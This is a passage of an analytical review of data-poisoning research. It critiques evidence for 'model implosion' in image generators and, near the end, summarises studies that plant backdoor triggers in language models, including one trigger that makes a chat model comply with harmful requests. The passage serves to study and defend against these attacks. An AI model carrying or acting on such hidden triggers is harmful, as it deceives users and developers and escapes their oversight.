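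Poisoning more concepts made little difference to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its utility was 0.170 with 250 poisoned concepts and 0.116 with 500. The researchers suspect that its decoder, which the developers had fine-tuned on high-quality pictures, works poorly with the unusual latents that a damaged model produces. But nearly all of the loss appears at the lowest dose, so the fine-tuning procedure itself may also be a cause.

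On SDXL, utility fell from 0.877 to 0.495 with 100 poisoned concepts, 0.456 with 250 and 0.384 with 500. Ding and colleagues conclude that both newer models implode faster than Stable Diffusion 1.5. For SDXL this is true only at 100 concepts, because at 250 and 500 its utility was slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

Utility started lower in models trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs, at 0.728, and dropped to 0.522 with 100 poisoned concepts. It was 0.468 with 250 and 0.478 with 500, so doubling the number of concepts did no further harm by this measure.

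It is unclear how much poison these models received. The description of the experiment gives 40 samples per concept, but the general set-up defines the number as 0.08% of the training set, which is 120 for 150,000 pairs. The larger number is probably correct, because Ding and colleagues report the same average mismatch between pictures and captions (one part of their Alignment Difficulty score) for this dataset as for the fine-tuning set of 50,000. With 500 poisoned concepts, the mismatch is 0.703 in both sets, whereas 40 samples per concept would have given about 0.58 in the larger one.

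### ImageNet and CIFAR10

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Ding and colleagues trained a model on all of it and then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 pairs, 50 for each of 100 classes. They gave some of these classes wrong labels and used an image classifier to judge the results.

With 10 poisoned classes, the model drew those classes correctly only 1.3% of the time. Accuracy on the other 990 fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%. This looks like ten separate attacks that each worked and did little other harm. With 50 poisoned classes, accuracy on the rest fell to 56.7%, and with 100 it fell to 19.0%. The researchers place the start of implosion beyond 50 classes.

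When all 100 classes are poisoned, however, the fine-tuning set contains no correct pairs. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that training on poison alone damages unrelated concepts even when the attack has a single target, and that one correct picture repairs much of the damage. The worst ImageNet result may therefore be due more to the lack of clean data than to the number of poisoned classes.

The researchers also trained a model from scratch on CIFAR10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten classes. They kept all 5,000 correct pictures of each class and added 3,000 mislabelled ones to every class they poisoned. They say that this model does not implode, and suggest that ten simple labels are easy enough to learn even when some pictures are mislabelled. Accuracy on the clean classes stopped falling as they poisoned more classes. It was 0.679 with four poisoned classes, 0.680 with six and 0.874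 with eight.

CIFAR10 is weak support for the claim that a small vocabulary protects a model. With just two classes poisoned, accuracy on the eight clean ones was 0.620, compared with 0.964 for the unpoisoned model. More than a third of the pictures for the clean classes were therefore wrong, while accuracy on the two poisoned classes was higher, at 0.803. The theory of implosion is supposed to explain this kind of damage to clean classes, but Ding and colleagues overlook it in their conclusion. They attribute the erratic numbers to large differences between the ten classes. Chance differences between training runs could also play a part, since the results come without error ranges.

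### What share of the data was poison

In the largest run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the poison made up 40% of the fine-tuning set but only about 0.01% of all the pairs the model had been trained on. The following shares are calculated from the sample counts in the two papers. SDXL has two values because Shan and colleagues give two sizes for the clean part of its update, 100,000 and 50,000 pairs.

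| Poisoned concepts | Ding and colleagues, fine-tuning set | Shan and colleagues, SDXL update | Shan and colleagues, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 9% or 17% | 1.0% |
| 250 | 20% | 20% or 33% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 40% | 33% or 50% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | not tested | 50% or 67% | 9.1% |

A model getting worse is much less surprising when two in five of its new captions are false than when one image-caption pair in ten thousand is false.

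This difference affects whether outsiders could do this to a commercial model. Suppose a developer updates a model with 50 million pictures. If the damage depends on the poisoned share of the update, an attacker who needs 40% would have to supply 20 million false samples, which is out of reach for most attackers. If it depends on the number of samples per concept, poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each would take only 25,000 pictures. Both fine-tuning experiments used small updates, so their results fit either case.

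The model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch is better evidence that a modest share of poisoned data can damage a model. With 500 concepts poisoned, the poison made up less than 5% of all its training data, yet its CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.24. However, its training set of a million pairs was small for an image generator, and attackers would still have had to supply 50,000 poisoned pairs.

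### Why unpoisoned concepts suffer as much

When Ding and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time, with 1% of the fine-tuning set, the damage was easy to trace to that concept. Its pictures remained attractive but usually showed the wrong thing, and accuracy fell to 0.116. Accuracy on 500 unpoisoned nouns was 0.832.

The results look different when many concepts are poisoned. With 100 dirty-label concepts, accuracy was 0.638 for poisoned concepts and 0.656 for unpoisoned ones. In three of the six poisoned runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the poisoned concepts did better than the rest. If the damage spread outwards from each poisoned word, as in bleed-through, the poisoned words should do worst. The similar scores fit a general decline of the model better. Forty samples per word may be too few to overwrite it properly, but the false pairs for all the words together may be enough to disturb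 the whole network.

Part of the explanation may be that the "unpoisoned" words were poisoned as well. A real caption that mentions an apple usually contains other words, and the attack pairs all of them with a picture of a hat. When 40% of the captions have the wrong picture, most common words probably occur in many false pairs. The researchers kept generic words such as "photo" off their list of concepts to poison, but such words can still appear in the false pairs, and every test prompt began with "a photo of". Nightshade carries less of this risk because Shan and colleagues selected captions that focus on the poisoned concept.

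Ordinary bleed-through also adds up. In the single-concept tests on SDXL, about 18 of 2,000 concepts, or 0.9%, lay within a distance of 6 of the poisoned one, and they failed at least 69% of the time with 100 samples. If an attacker poisons n concepts at random from a similar pool, the chance that a given other concept has none of them within that distance is

0.991ⁿ

About 40% of concepts would have no poisoned neighbour close enough to do serious damage when 100 concepts are poisoned, falling to 10% at 250 and 1% at 500. Much of the decline in SDXL's CLIP score could therefore come from many local attacks whose neighbourhoods overlap, without any new kind of failure.

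This rough calculation doesn't explain everything. Bleed-through from one attack usually produces a recognisable wrong object, while SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts produced something close to noise. The calculation also fits the Stable Diffusion 1.5 results less well, because overlapping neighbourhoods should still leave the poisoned concepts worse off than the others. Ding and colleagues note that 78.4% of the nouns in the never-poisoned group had no synonym among the candidates for poisoning. That rules out synonyms as the main cause, but more loosely related concepts could still contribute, since they were also damaged in the single-concept tests.

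### The missing controls

A fall in utility from 0.884 to 0.356 can be attributed to the poison only if the same fine-tuning on clean data leaves the model intact. Ding and colleagues list a benign model and say they are comparing fine-tuning on benign data with fine-tuning on poisoned data. But they give a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, only for the poisoned models (0.00004). They don't specify in either the published paper or the extended version that the benign model had the same rate. The benign model's accuracy of 0.90 is also exactly what the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 should score by definition, because the researchers set the threshold at that model's 10th percentile. The benign model may not have been fine-tuned at all.

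The single-concept models can partly fill this gap. They count as poisoned models, so the stated learning rate should apply to them, and they kept an accuracy of 0.832 on unpoisoned nouns. Fine-tuning at this rate therefore seems to lower accuracy by about seven points at most, far less than the fall to 0.34 with 500 poisoned concepts. The comparison is weaker if these models trained on 20,000 pairs, the number the researchers give for their other single-concept experiment. Shan and colleagues' results have a similar check, because their updates with a single poisoned concept left unrelated concepts unharmed. Ding and colleagues report no single-concept test for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the fine-tuning procedure is most suspect.

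Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the dirty-label pictures, so in the largest run on that model, 40% of the fine-tuning set was the model's own output. Such pictures could do harm even with accurate captions, for example by being too much alike. The obvious control would be to train on the same pictures with correct captions, but Ding and colleagues describe no such run.

Synthetic pictures probably do not explain all of the damage. The clean-label samples were not generated pictures of the wrong object, yet they still reduced utility to 0.473. They are an imperfect substitute for the control, because the alterations pull their latents towards pictures of another concept and may leave visible traces. With 500 concepts, fewer pictures passed the aesthetics test after clean-label poisoning (72.1%) than after dirty-label poisoning (76.6%). In the ImageNet and CIFAR10 experiments, the poison appears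 to be ordinary photographs with wrong labels, so synthetic data would not explain the damage there.

The most serious gap is in the evidence for the central claim, that poisoning many concepts is worse than poisoning a few. In both papers, each extra concept brings its own 40 or 100 samples, so the number of concepts and the share of poisoned data always rise together. A better test, which neither paper reports, would hold the total number of poisoned samples fixed. An attacker with 10,000 false samples could spread them over 250 concepts, with 40 for each, or concentrate them on 25, with 400 for each. If both versions did the same damage to unpoisoned concepts, the share of false captions would explain the results, and the number of concepts would not matter.

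Comparisons between experiments suggest that the number of poisoned concepts matters. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues made poison a quarter of their fine-tuning set but aimed it at only 25 concepts, and their models often drew the intended replacements. With 20% poison spread over 250 concepts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched the prompt less than half the time. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, about 9% poison spread over 1,000 concepts moved the CLIP score 82% of the way from the clean model's score to that of noise. On SDXL, 9% or 17% poison spread over 100 concepts moved the score only 46% of the way. But these experiments also differ in their models, training procedures and, in the first comparison, measures of success. Running the 25-concept and 250-concept versions on the same model would provide much stronger evidence and need no new method.

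## Why many poisoned concepts might break the whole model

In every implosion experiment so far, poisoning more concepts also meant adding more false captions. A good theory would help show which one does the damage. Ding and colleagues proposed the first formal account of implosion alongside their experiments. They define a score for how hard a set of training pairs is to learn, prove a theorem about how poison changes that score, and conjecture, without proof, that a model implodes when the score gets too high.

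### Words and pictures as two graphs

Ding and colleagues model the denoiser's many cross-attention layers as a much simpler mapping between two large graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each point in the text graph is the vector of a possible caption, and each point in the image graph is the vector of a picture. The lines show how similar two points are, so "dog" has a strong link to "puppy", and a photograph of a terrier has a strong link to one of a husky. The mapping goes from the text graph to the image graph and gives the picture to draw for any caption.

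Training has to find a good mapping, and two rough guides narrow the search. One is a general measure of how well a picture fits a caption. If that measure were perfect, the mapping could match each caption to the picture that fits it best without any training data. The other guide is the shape of the graphs, since similar captions should lead to similar pictures. Both guides contain errors, so the mapping also needs the training pairs as anchors. Each pair ties one point in the text graph to one point in the image graph. A false pair that ties "dog" to a picture of a cat goes against both guides, because the picture does not fit the caption and "dog" is mapped far from "puppy".

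To simplify the problem, Ding and colleagues assume that each picture belongs to exactly one caption, whereas a real generator has to produce many different pictures for "a dog". They also leave out the noise and the step-by-step denoising.

### The score

Alignment Difficulty, or AD, measures how far a set of training pairs departs from the two guides. For N pairs of a picture xᵢ and a caption yᵢ, it is

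AD = (α/N) · Σᵢ d(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σᵢ,ₖ |dₚ(xᵢ, xₖ) − dₜ(yᵢ, yₖ)|

In the first sum, d is the mismatch between a picture and its own caption, and the average of d over all pairs is the feature term. The second sum compares every pair with every other pair, where dₚ is the distance between the two pictures and dₜ is the distance between their captions. If two captions about dogs are paired with pictures of a dog and a hat, the captions are close but the pictures are far apart, and the difference adds to the score. The average of these differences is the structure term. The feature term has weight α, which is between 0 and 1, and the structure term has weight 1 − α.

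Ding and colleagues adapted the formula from the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two graphs are without knowing in advance which points match. Here, the matches are already known from the training pairs. All three distances are cosine distances between CLIP vectors, rescaled from 0 to 1. The researchers set α to 0.8 because that value had worked best in earlier research on matching pictures with text.

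For the clean fine-tuning set, the feature term is 0.514 and the structure term 0.1493, so

AD = 0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2 × 0.1493 = 0.441

With 500 concepts poisoned by dirty-label samples, the terms are 0.703 and 0.1440, and AD rises to 0.592.

All of the increase comes from the feature term, which is simply the average mismatch between pictures and captions as measured by CLIP. The published averages imply a mismatch of about 0.51 for a clean pair and 0.98 for a dirty-label pair. Replacing a share ρ of the clean pairs with dirty-label ones therefore raises AD by roughly

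0.8 × (0.98 − 0.51) × ρ ≈ 0.38ρ

For ρ = 0.4 this gives 0.15, which matches the measured rise. So for one kind of poison, AD in effect measures how many captions are false, and it hardly depends on the number of concepts.

The formula divides by N, so its result depends on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. If AD determines the damage, an attacker needs more poisoned samples for a larger update, which would help developers of large models.

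The score for a fine-tuned model should also take the original training data into account. Pooling the old and new pairs would make the new ones almost disappear among more than 170 million others. Ding and colleagues argue that this would understate their effect, because fine-tuning starts from the learned weights and changes them directly. They propose a weighted sum instead:

(1 − w) · AD(old data) + w · AD(new data)

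They give no value for w. The formula can therefore predict that more poison makes learning harder, but not by how much.

### One poisoned concept and many

Suppose an attacker puts 200 false samples for "bird" into a fine-tuning set of 20,000, so that ρ is 0.01. Ding and colleagues show that AD then rises by at most

α · ρ · Δ₁ + 2(1 − α) · ρ · ((nₚ + nₜ)/N − ρ) · Δ₂

Here nₚ and nₜ are the numbers of samples for the poisoned concept and its replacement. Δ₁ is the most that one false sample can add to the mismatch, Δ₂ is the most it can add to a difference in structure, and neither exceeds 1. The first part is at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. If the two concepts together make up 2% of the set, the second part is at most 0.00004. In the paper's tests with 1% poison, AD was 0.4444, compared with 0.441 for clean data.

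They conjecture from this that a model can learn a few false pairs for one concept as easily as true ones, so the attack works and other concepts stay intact. The conjecture leaves out bleed-through. AD stays low in this case because there is little poison, not because the poison targets a single concept. With 40% poison for one concept, the first part of the bound would be 0.32 instead of 0.008.

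The theorem applies when clean samples of different concepts are well separated, among both pictures and captions. In that case, some configuration of the poisoned data makes AD increase with the number of poisoned concepts.

"Well separated" has a strict meaning in the proof. The distance between two samples is 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't, which puts "puppy" as far from "dog" as "bicycle" is. Every concept has n clean samples. For each of K poisoned concepts, the attacker replaces m of these with pictures of another concept, and no two poisoned concepts share a replacement. Clean data then have an AD of 0, and poisoned data have an AD of at least

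K · (αm/N + 4(1 − α) · m(n − m)/N²)

This grows with K, which proves the theorem. The phrase "there exists a configuration" limits the result to arrangements like this one, so it does not cover every choice of replacements. In the experiments, the researchers picked replacements at random for words that are often related.

The formula can also separate the effect of the number of concepts from the effect of the amount of poison. With 50,000 samples spread evenly over 500 concepts and α at 0.8, an attacker with 4,000 false samples could poison 50 concepts with 80 samples each, which gives an AD of 0.06403, or 400 concepts with 10 each, which gives 0.06412. Poisoning eight times as many concepts raises the score by about 0.14%. The theorem holds almost entirely because each additional poisoned concept brings more false samples, so it gives little support to the idea that the number of concepts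 matters in itself.

### Averages that depict nothing

Ding and colleagues offer a separate conjecture about how a high AD score leads to an imploded model. They suggest that when enough concepts are poisoned, AD exceeds the model's learning capacity, and the model then maps each caption to a weighted average of the pictures that the training data associate with it.

The proposed cause is entanglement. In the poisoned data, the word "apple" is paired with pictures of both apples and hats, while "hat" is paired with pictures of hats and perhaps turtles. As the attacker adds more of these pairings, each word, even one that nobody poisoned, becomes connected to more unrelated pictures. The average of very different image vectors may not match any recognisable picture. The output could then have little content, which would fit the scattered noise in the cross-attention maps.

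However, contradictory captions alone don't make a diffusion model draw averages. Suppose half of the training pictures captioned "dog" show cats. At the start of denoising, the best estimate of the finished picture is a blend of the two animals. But as the noise decreases, the unfinished picture starts to look more like one animal, and the best estimate shifts toward that animal. A model that has learned these data well will draw a dog about half of the time and a cat the other half. The conjecture therefore depends on the model failing to learn the data.

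The model's failure is not obviously due to limited capacity. Ding and colleagues do not define capacity in measurable terms or estimate it for any model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned from more than 170 million pairs, so 20,000 false ones seem unlikely to exhaust its capacity. The fine-tuning may have been too short or too unstable for the model to absorb so many changes. Training longer on the same poisoned data would help distinguish these explanations. The pictures should remain meaningless if capacity is the limit, but the model should start to draw hats for "apple" if it only needed more time.

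The high aesthetics scores from the worst run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are another difficulty, because averages that depict nothing should fail that test.

### How well AD predicts the damage

Ding and colleagues report a strong connection between AD and the performance of poisoned models. The table below lists their runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in order of AD. If AD measured what makes a model fail, utility (the share of pictures that both match the prompt and look attractive) should fall from each row to the next.

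| Poison | Feature term | Structure term | AD | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.514 | 0.1493 | 0.441 | 0.884 |
| clean-label, 100 concepts | 0.520 | 0.1478 | 0.446 | 0.663 |
| clean-label, 250 concepts | 0.531 | 0.1445 | 0.453 | 0.552 |
| clean-label, 500 concepts | 0.547 | 0.1369 | 0.465 | 0.473 |
| dirty-label, 100 concepts | 0.551 | 0.1475 | 0.470 | 0.576 |
| dirty-label, 250 concepts | 0.608 | 0.1463 | 0.515 | 0.416 |
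| dirty-label, 500 concepts | 0.703 | 0.1440 | 0.592 | 0.356 |

Within each kind of poison, utility falls as AD rises. This only weakly supports the theory, because the amount of poison rises too, and that would also be expected to lower utility. The prediction fails when the two kinds are compared, since clean-label poison for 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than dirty-label poison for 100 but does more damage.

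Ding and colleagues say that clean-label poison works more slowly because the altered pictures still fit their captions, which lowers the samples' AD. This explanation gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. Clean-label poison for 100 concepts raised AD by only 0.005, yet utility fell by 22 points. The single-concept attack raised AD by 0.003, and the researchers call the result nearly identical to clean data.

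A likely reason is that AD measures the distances with CLIP. The CLIP vector of a clean-label picture apparently stays fairly close to the caption's, but the denoiser trains on the latent, which the attacker has altered. AD therefore misses most of the mismatch that affects training. The researchers used CLIP so that the score would not depend on a particular model. Computing the mismatch from the model's own latents might work better for clean-label poison.

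The same problem would affect the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch. With 500 poisoned concepts, clean-label samples made up 4.8% of its data. If their mismatch was similar to that in the table, AD would have risen by only about 0.003, as in the harmless single-concept case. Yet the model's CLIP score fell most of the way to the score for random noise.

AD also doesn't reflect differences between models, because it depends only on the training pairs. The dirty-label set for 100 concepts has an AD of 0.470 whichever model is trained on it, but utility after training was 0.576 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.181 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. If the decoder is responsible, as Ding and colleagues suspect, predicting the damage also requires information about the model.

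In the models trained from scratch, AD rose from 0.516 to 0.592 between 250 and 500 poisoned concepts, but utility stayed about the same. On CIFAR10, AD rose from 0.138 to 0.433 without "implosion". Accuracy on the clean classes was higher at an AD of 0.391 than at 0.210.

The researchers warn that AD values from different datasets are not comparable, so the CIFAR10 result does not refute their theory. They also say their analysis can't give the value at which a model implodes, because this depends on the architecture and the vectors it uses. These limits are reasonable for a first theory, but without a threshold or comparisons between datasets, few results could prove it wrong.

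The results for the structure term are the hardest to reconcile with the conjecture about entanglement. This term is the only part of AD that reflects relations between concepts, so one would expect it to rise as concepts become entangled. It does rise in the theorem's idealised setting, but in all the runs in the table it is lower than for clean data, and it falls further as more concepts are poisoned. Ding and colleagues suggest that random replacements change the structure in many directions that partly cancel out. They add that clean data already have a complicated structure, and that the poison introduces somewhat stronger links between pictures and text.

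Either explanation may be correct, but the decline means AD rises only because the feature term has most of the weight. The researchers also tried α = 0.5, and AD still increased with the number of poisoned concepts. With α below about 0.27, however, adding clean-label poison for 500 concepts would lower the score while the model got much worse. AD is a reasonable gauge of how many captions are false, but it doesn't explain why false captions about apples should ruin pictures of seashells.

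### Conflicting pulls on shared weights

A rival description starts from the weights instead of the data. For each training sample, the training program computes a gradient, which specifies how the error on that sample would change with each weight. The program then moves the weights so as to reduce the total error. Let gᵢ be the gradient for concept i and η the size of a small training step. The error on concept i then changes by about

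−η · (‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ · gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j in the update. The first term always reduces the error, because it comes from the concept's own samples. A product gᵢ · gⱼ is negative when the two concepts pull the shared weights in opposing directions, and training on concept j then makes concept i worse. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), on training one model for robots with different bodies, derives a formal bound with the same division into a helpful term and cross terms.

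*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to implosion. It proposes that when many false pairs train the model towards incompatible pictures, the competing gradients gradually degrade the representations that the concepts share. Cross-attention patterns for different words also start to overlap, so the model no longer matches each word to the right part of the picture. The paper presents this account as an extension of the work by Ding and colleagues, but supports it with a formula rather than measured gradients. Wang and colleagues also put 500 concept pairs into one model without implosion, so a large number of concepts is not enough on its own to cause it.

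The formula gives a simple reason why unpoisoned concepts suffer. If the update contains no pictures of seashells, "seashell" has no gradient of its own, so nothing corrects the changes that other concepts cause. The formula also helps explain an earlier result by Wu, Yu and colleagues, who repaired much of the damage from an attack on "cat" by adding one correct picture of a dog. That picture's gradient probably opposed the poison in weights that "truck" and "airplane" also use.

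Measurements in related fields show that such conflicts occur. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) examined a system that edits pictures from written instructions, using one set of added weights for all editing tasks. Gradients from different tasks often pointed in opposing directions, in a structured rather than random pattern. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) compared understanding pictures with generating them in a single model. The changes in error predicted from the gradients had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual changes. However, both studies concern conflicts between tasks, and two words in an image generator may interfere less or differently.

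Measurements over a whole model can miss such conflicts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracked the gradients for mathematics and question answering while a language model trained on both. Over the whole model, the two gradients were almost unrelated throughout training, yet performance in mathematics later fell. Conflict appeared only in the gradients of individual parts of the network. A test of this account on poisoned image generators should therefore compare the gradients for "apple" and "seashell" layer by layer. No such measurement seems to exist, so gradient conflict is a plausible mechanism for implosion but lacks direct evidence.

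### Drift from the original weights

Some of the best evidence on how changes to many concepts interfere comes from research on removing concepts from models, for example for copyright reasons. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 styles and 20 objects with more than 98% accuracy. They used existing methods to remove either 12 styles or 12 objects. One of these methods teaches the model to respond to the unwanted concept with a harmless substitute, which is close to what dirty-label poison does.

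When the researchers removed the concepts one after another, the model also lost concepts it was supposed to keep. After 12 removals, it no longer produced meaningful pictures. When they went back to the original model and removed all 12 together, it kept its other abilities much better. Both methods removed the same 12 concepts, so the number of concepts can't explain the difference. AD probably can't either, because it doesn't account for the order of training.

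What did differ was how far the weights had moved from their original values. This distance grew dramatically with each successive removal, but stayed almost constant when the researchers removed the concepts together. They relate it to the damage with a standard approximation from calculus. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones and L for the error on the concepts to keep, then

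|L(θ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ‖∇L(θ₀)‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖ + ½‖H‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where ∇L is the gradient of that error and H describes its curvature. This is only an upper limit. Weights that stay close to the original must preserve the other concepts, but weights that move far away need not ruin them. The experiments add stronger support, because methods that limited the drift also preserved more of the other concepts.

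Drift is a less certain explanation for implosion. Ding and colleagues mixed all their poisoned concepts in one round of training, which resembles the simultaneous removal that did little harm. But they poisoned up to 500 concepts instead of 12, and false pairs with large errors may push the weights further than clean pairs. They don't report how far the weights moved. Comparing this distance for clean and poisoned fine-tuning would be an easy way to test the explanation.

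### How much room there is for harmless changes

Two different words can also interfere for a purely geometric reason. In the earlier outline of bleed-through, poisoning "dog" adds a change Δ to a matrix of cross-attention weights. This shifts the matrix's output for another word with vector v by Δ · v, so that output stays unchanged only if Δ · v is zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, studied this problem for methods that remove concepts by editing such matrices directly. Earlier methods look for a compromise between changing the target words and preserving the others. They always leave some error on the words to preserve, and these errors accumulate as the number of targets grows. The number of independent directions in which an edit can avoid all the protected words is

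d − r

where d is the length of a word vector and r is the number of independent directions that the protected words occupy. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, d is 768. Protecting 768 words with independent vectors would leave no room for an edit, and the captions in LAION-Aesthetic contain more than 10,000 nouns for objects. It is therefore impossible to change one word in such a layer while leaving every other word exactly as it was.

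The side effects of a single attack can be too small to notice, but they add up over many attacks. If each of 500 attacks shifts "bicycle" by a small amount r′, and the directions are unrelated to each other, the combined shift is about √500 · r′, or 22 times the shift from one attack. If all the shifts point in the same direction, the combined shift is 500 times as large. This would explain why attacks that individually leave distant concepts unharmed can damage them together, though it does not predict when the pictures turn into noise.

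The same study also shows that changing many concepts need not damage the rest. Li and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from a model in about five seconds and kept other concepts largely intact. They did this by protecting only the words that an edit would affect most. When a model trains on poisoned data, the clean pairs in the update are the only such safeguard.

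## Whether false facts and hidden triggers spread in language models

False text about one subject could damage what a language model has learned about others, because the model stores many associations in shared weights. This could happen even in a text-only model, which has no link between words and pictures to break. Most experiments on poisoned language models focus on how little poisoned data an attacker needs to plant one chosen behaviour, so evidence about effects on other behaviour usually comes from the control tests.

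### How little it takes to plant a trigger

The largest of these experiments planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up tag), then 400 to 900 random tokens.

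The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable the tokens are and is high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

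Each model normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The larger models therefore trained on far more clean text, so the same 250 poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. The shares below assume 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average that Souly and colleagues give.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of all tokens |
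|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from the first row to the last, yet the attack worked about equally well on all four model sizes. Earlier work had measured poison only as a share. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that the same kind of attack needed only 0.001% of the training data. But in that study, models of every size trained on the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed number of documents, and the results couldn't show which mattered.

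Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after three made-up Latin words. Even when they varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many the model had seen. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service. With 50 to 90 poisoned samples, it learned to switch to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000 samples or 100,000.

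The researchers also used the three Latin words to make Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model, comply with harmful requests. For a fine-tuning set of n samples that includes β poisoned ones, they fitted the success rate with

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that small changes to the data could lead to a different formula, but the number of poisoned samples needed clearly grows very slowly as the set grows.

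### Why the number matters more than the share

The rough count from the image experiments suggests an explanation. Poison for "dog" had to outweigh the clean samples about dogs, but a made-up trigger occurs in no clean text. However large the training set is, all the samples containing the trigger are poison, and the attacker needs only enough of them to form the new association.

The effect of the learning rate fits this account. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, because each sample moved the weights further. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean text. Some dilution does occur, as the German trigger slowly weakened when Pythia continued training on clean text alone.

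If this explanation is right, the constant number should not apply to false claims about familiar subjects. A false statement about vaccines competes with many true ones, so the amount of poison needed should grow with the amount of clean text about vaccines, much as it grew with the number of clean dog pictures when Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch. Souly and colleagues tested only triggers, so their result leaves this open and does not support the much broader claim that 250 documents can poison any model.

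It is also uncertain whether the number stays constant for much larger training sets. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, have made it possible to test this. They put harmless synthetic poisons into the original training data and published all of them, according to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025). They wanted to see whether the planted behaviour survives later tuning that does not reinforce it, and they kept the frequency of the poisons very low to limit unintended effects.

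Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model of Souly and colleagues. 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000003% of that data. The larger Apertus model also trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in their work, so it would test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant under quite different conditions. Nobody seems to have published results on these poisons yet.

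*Gaperon* (2025) describes a similar resource, a family of English and French models. Its developers planted two triggers of three Latin words each, one to make the models switch to French and the other to German, so that researchers could study how to detect and remove them.

### What happened without the trigger

The gibberish attack seems to have left the models' ordinary text intact, since the large gap in perplexity would not exist if they also wrote gibberish without the trigger. But this gap is a coarse test, and Souly and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the 72 models.

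One poisoned version of Pythia was tested on eight standard benchmarks. It had trained on five batches of entirely poisoned samples (5,120 in all), followed by 995 clean batches. Its scores differed from the original model's by at most one percentage point, which suggests that the trigger did no general harm.

They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, which is the closest this study comes to testing whether poison for "dog" affects "puppy". After training on fully poisoned batches, Pythia sometimes switched to German for these phrases too. Once clean training resumed, this side effect quickly disappeared, while the trigger itself weakened only slowly. When the researchers mixed clean samples into the poisoned batches, the poison hardly affected the similar phrases. Clean samples also protected the concepts around the target in the image experiments.

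The benchmark results for Llama 3.1 8B show why a poisoned model must be compared with one fine-tuned on clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and another on 1,000 clean samples. They then asked each model 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
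| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that sound harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The middle column shows that the clean fine-tuning caused more of the drop from 95% to 75% than the poison did, partly because it taught the model to answer freely instead of giving the letter of an option. Without that column, one would probably blame the poison for the drop. The poisoned model refused more harmless questions than the cleanly tuned one, but a ten-point difference on 100 questions could be chance. Ding and colleagues do not make clear whether their image experiments had an equivalent of the middle column.

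A planted response can even appear for a prompt that is nowhere in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to construct texts that teach a language model a secret response to a secret prompt, although the texts contain neither the prompt nor the response. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and benchmark scores did not fall. The poison changed behaviour beyond what the poisoned text contained, but the researchers had designed it to do so.

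Backdoor studies are limited evidence on whether poison spreads, because an attacker who plants a trigger wants the model to behave normally without it. The poisoned documents help by starting with normal text, and they attach a new behaviour to a phrase that had no meaning. False captions about dogs change the meaning of a word the model already uses, so the closer comparison in language models is false text about familiar subjects.

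### False medical articles

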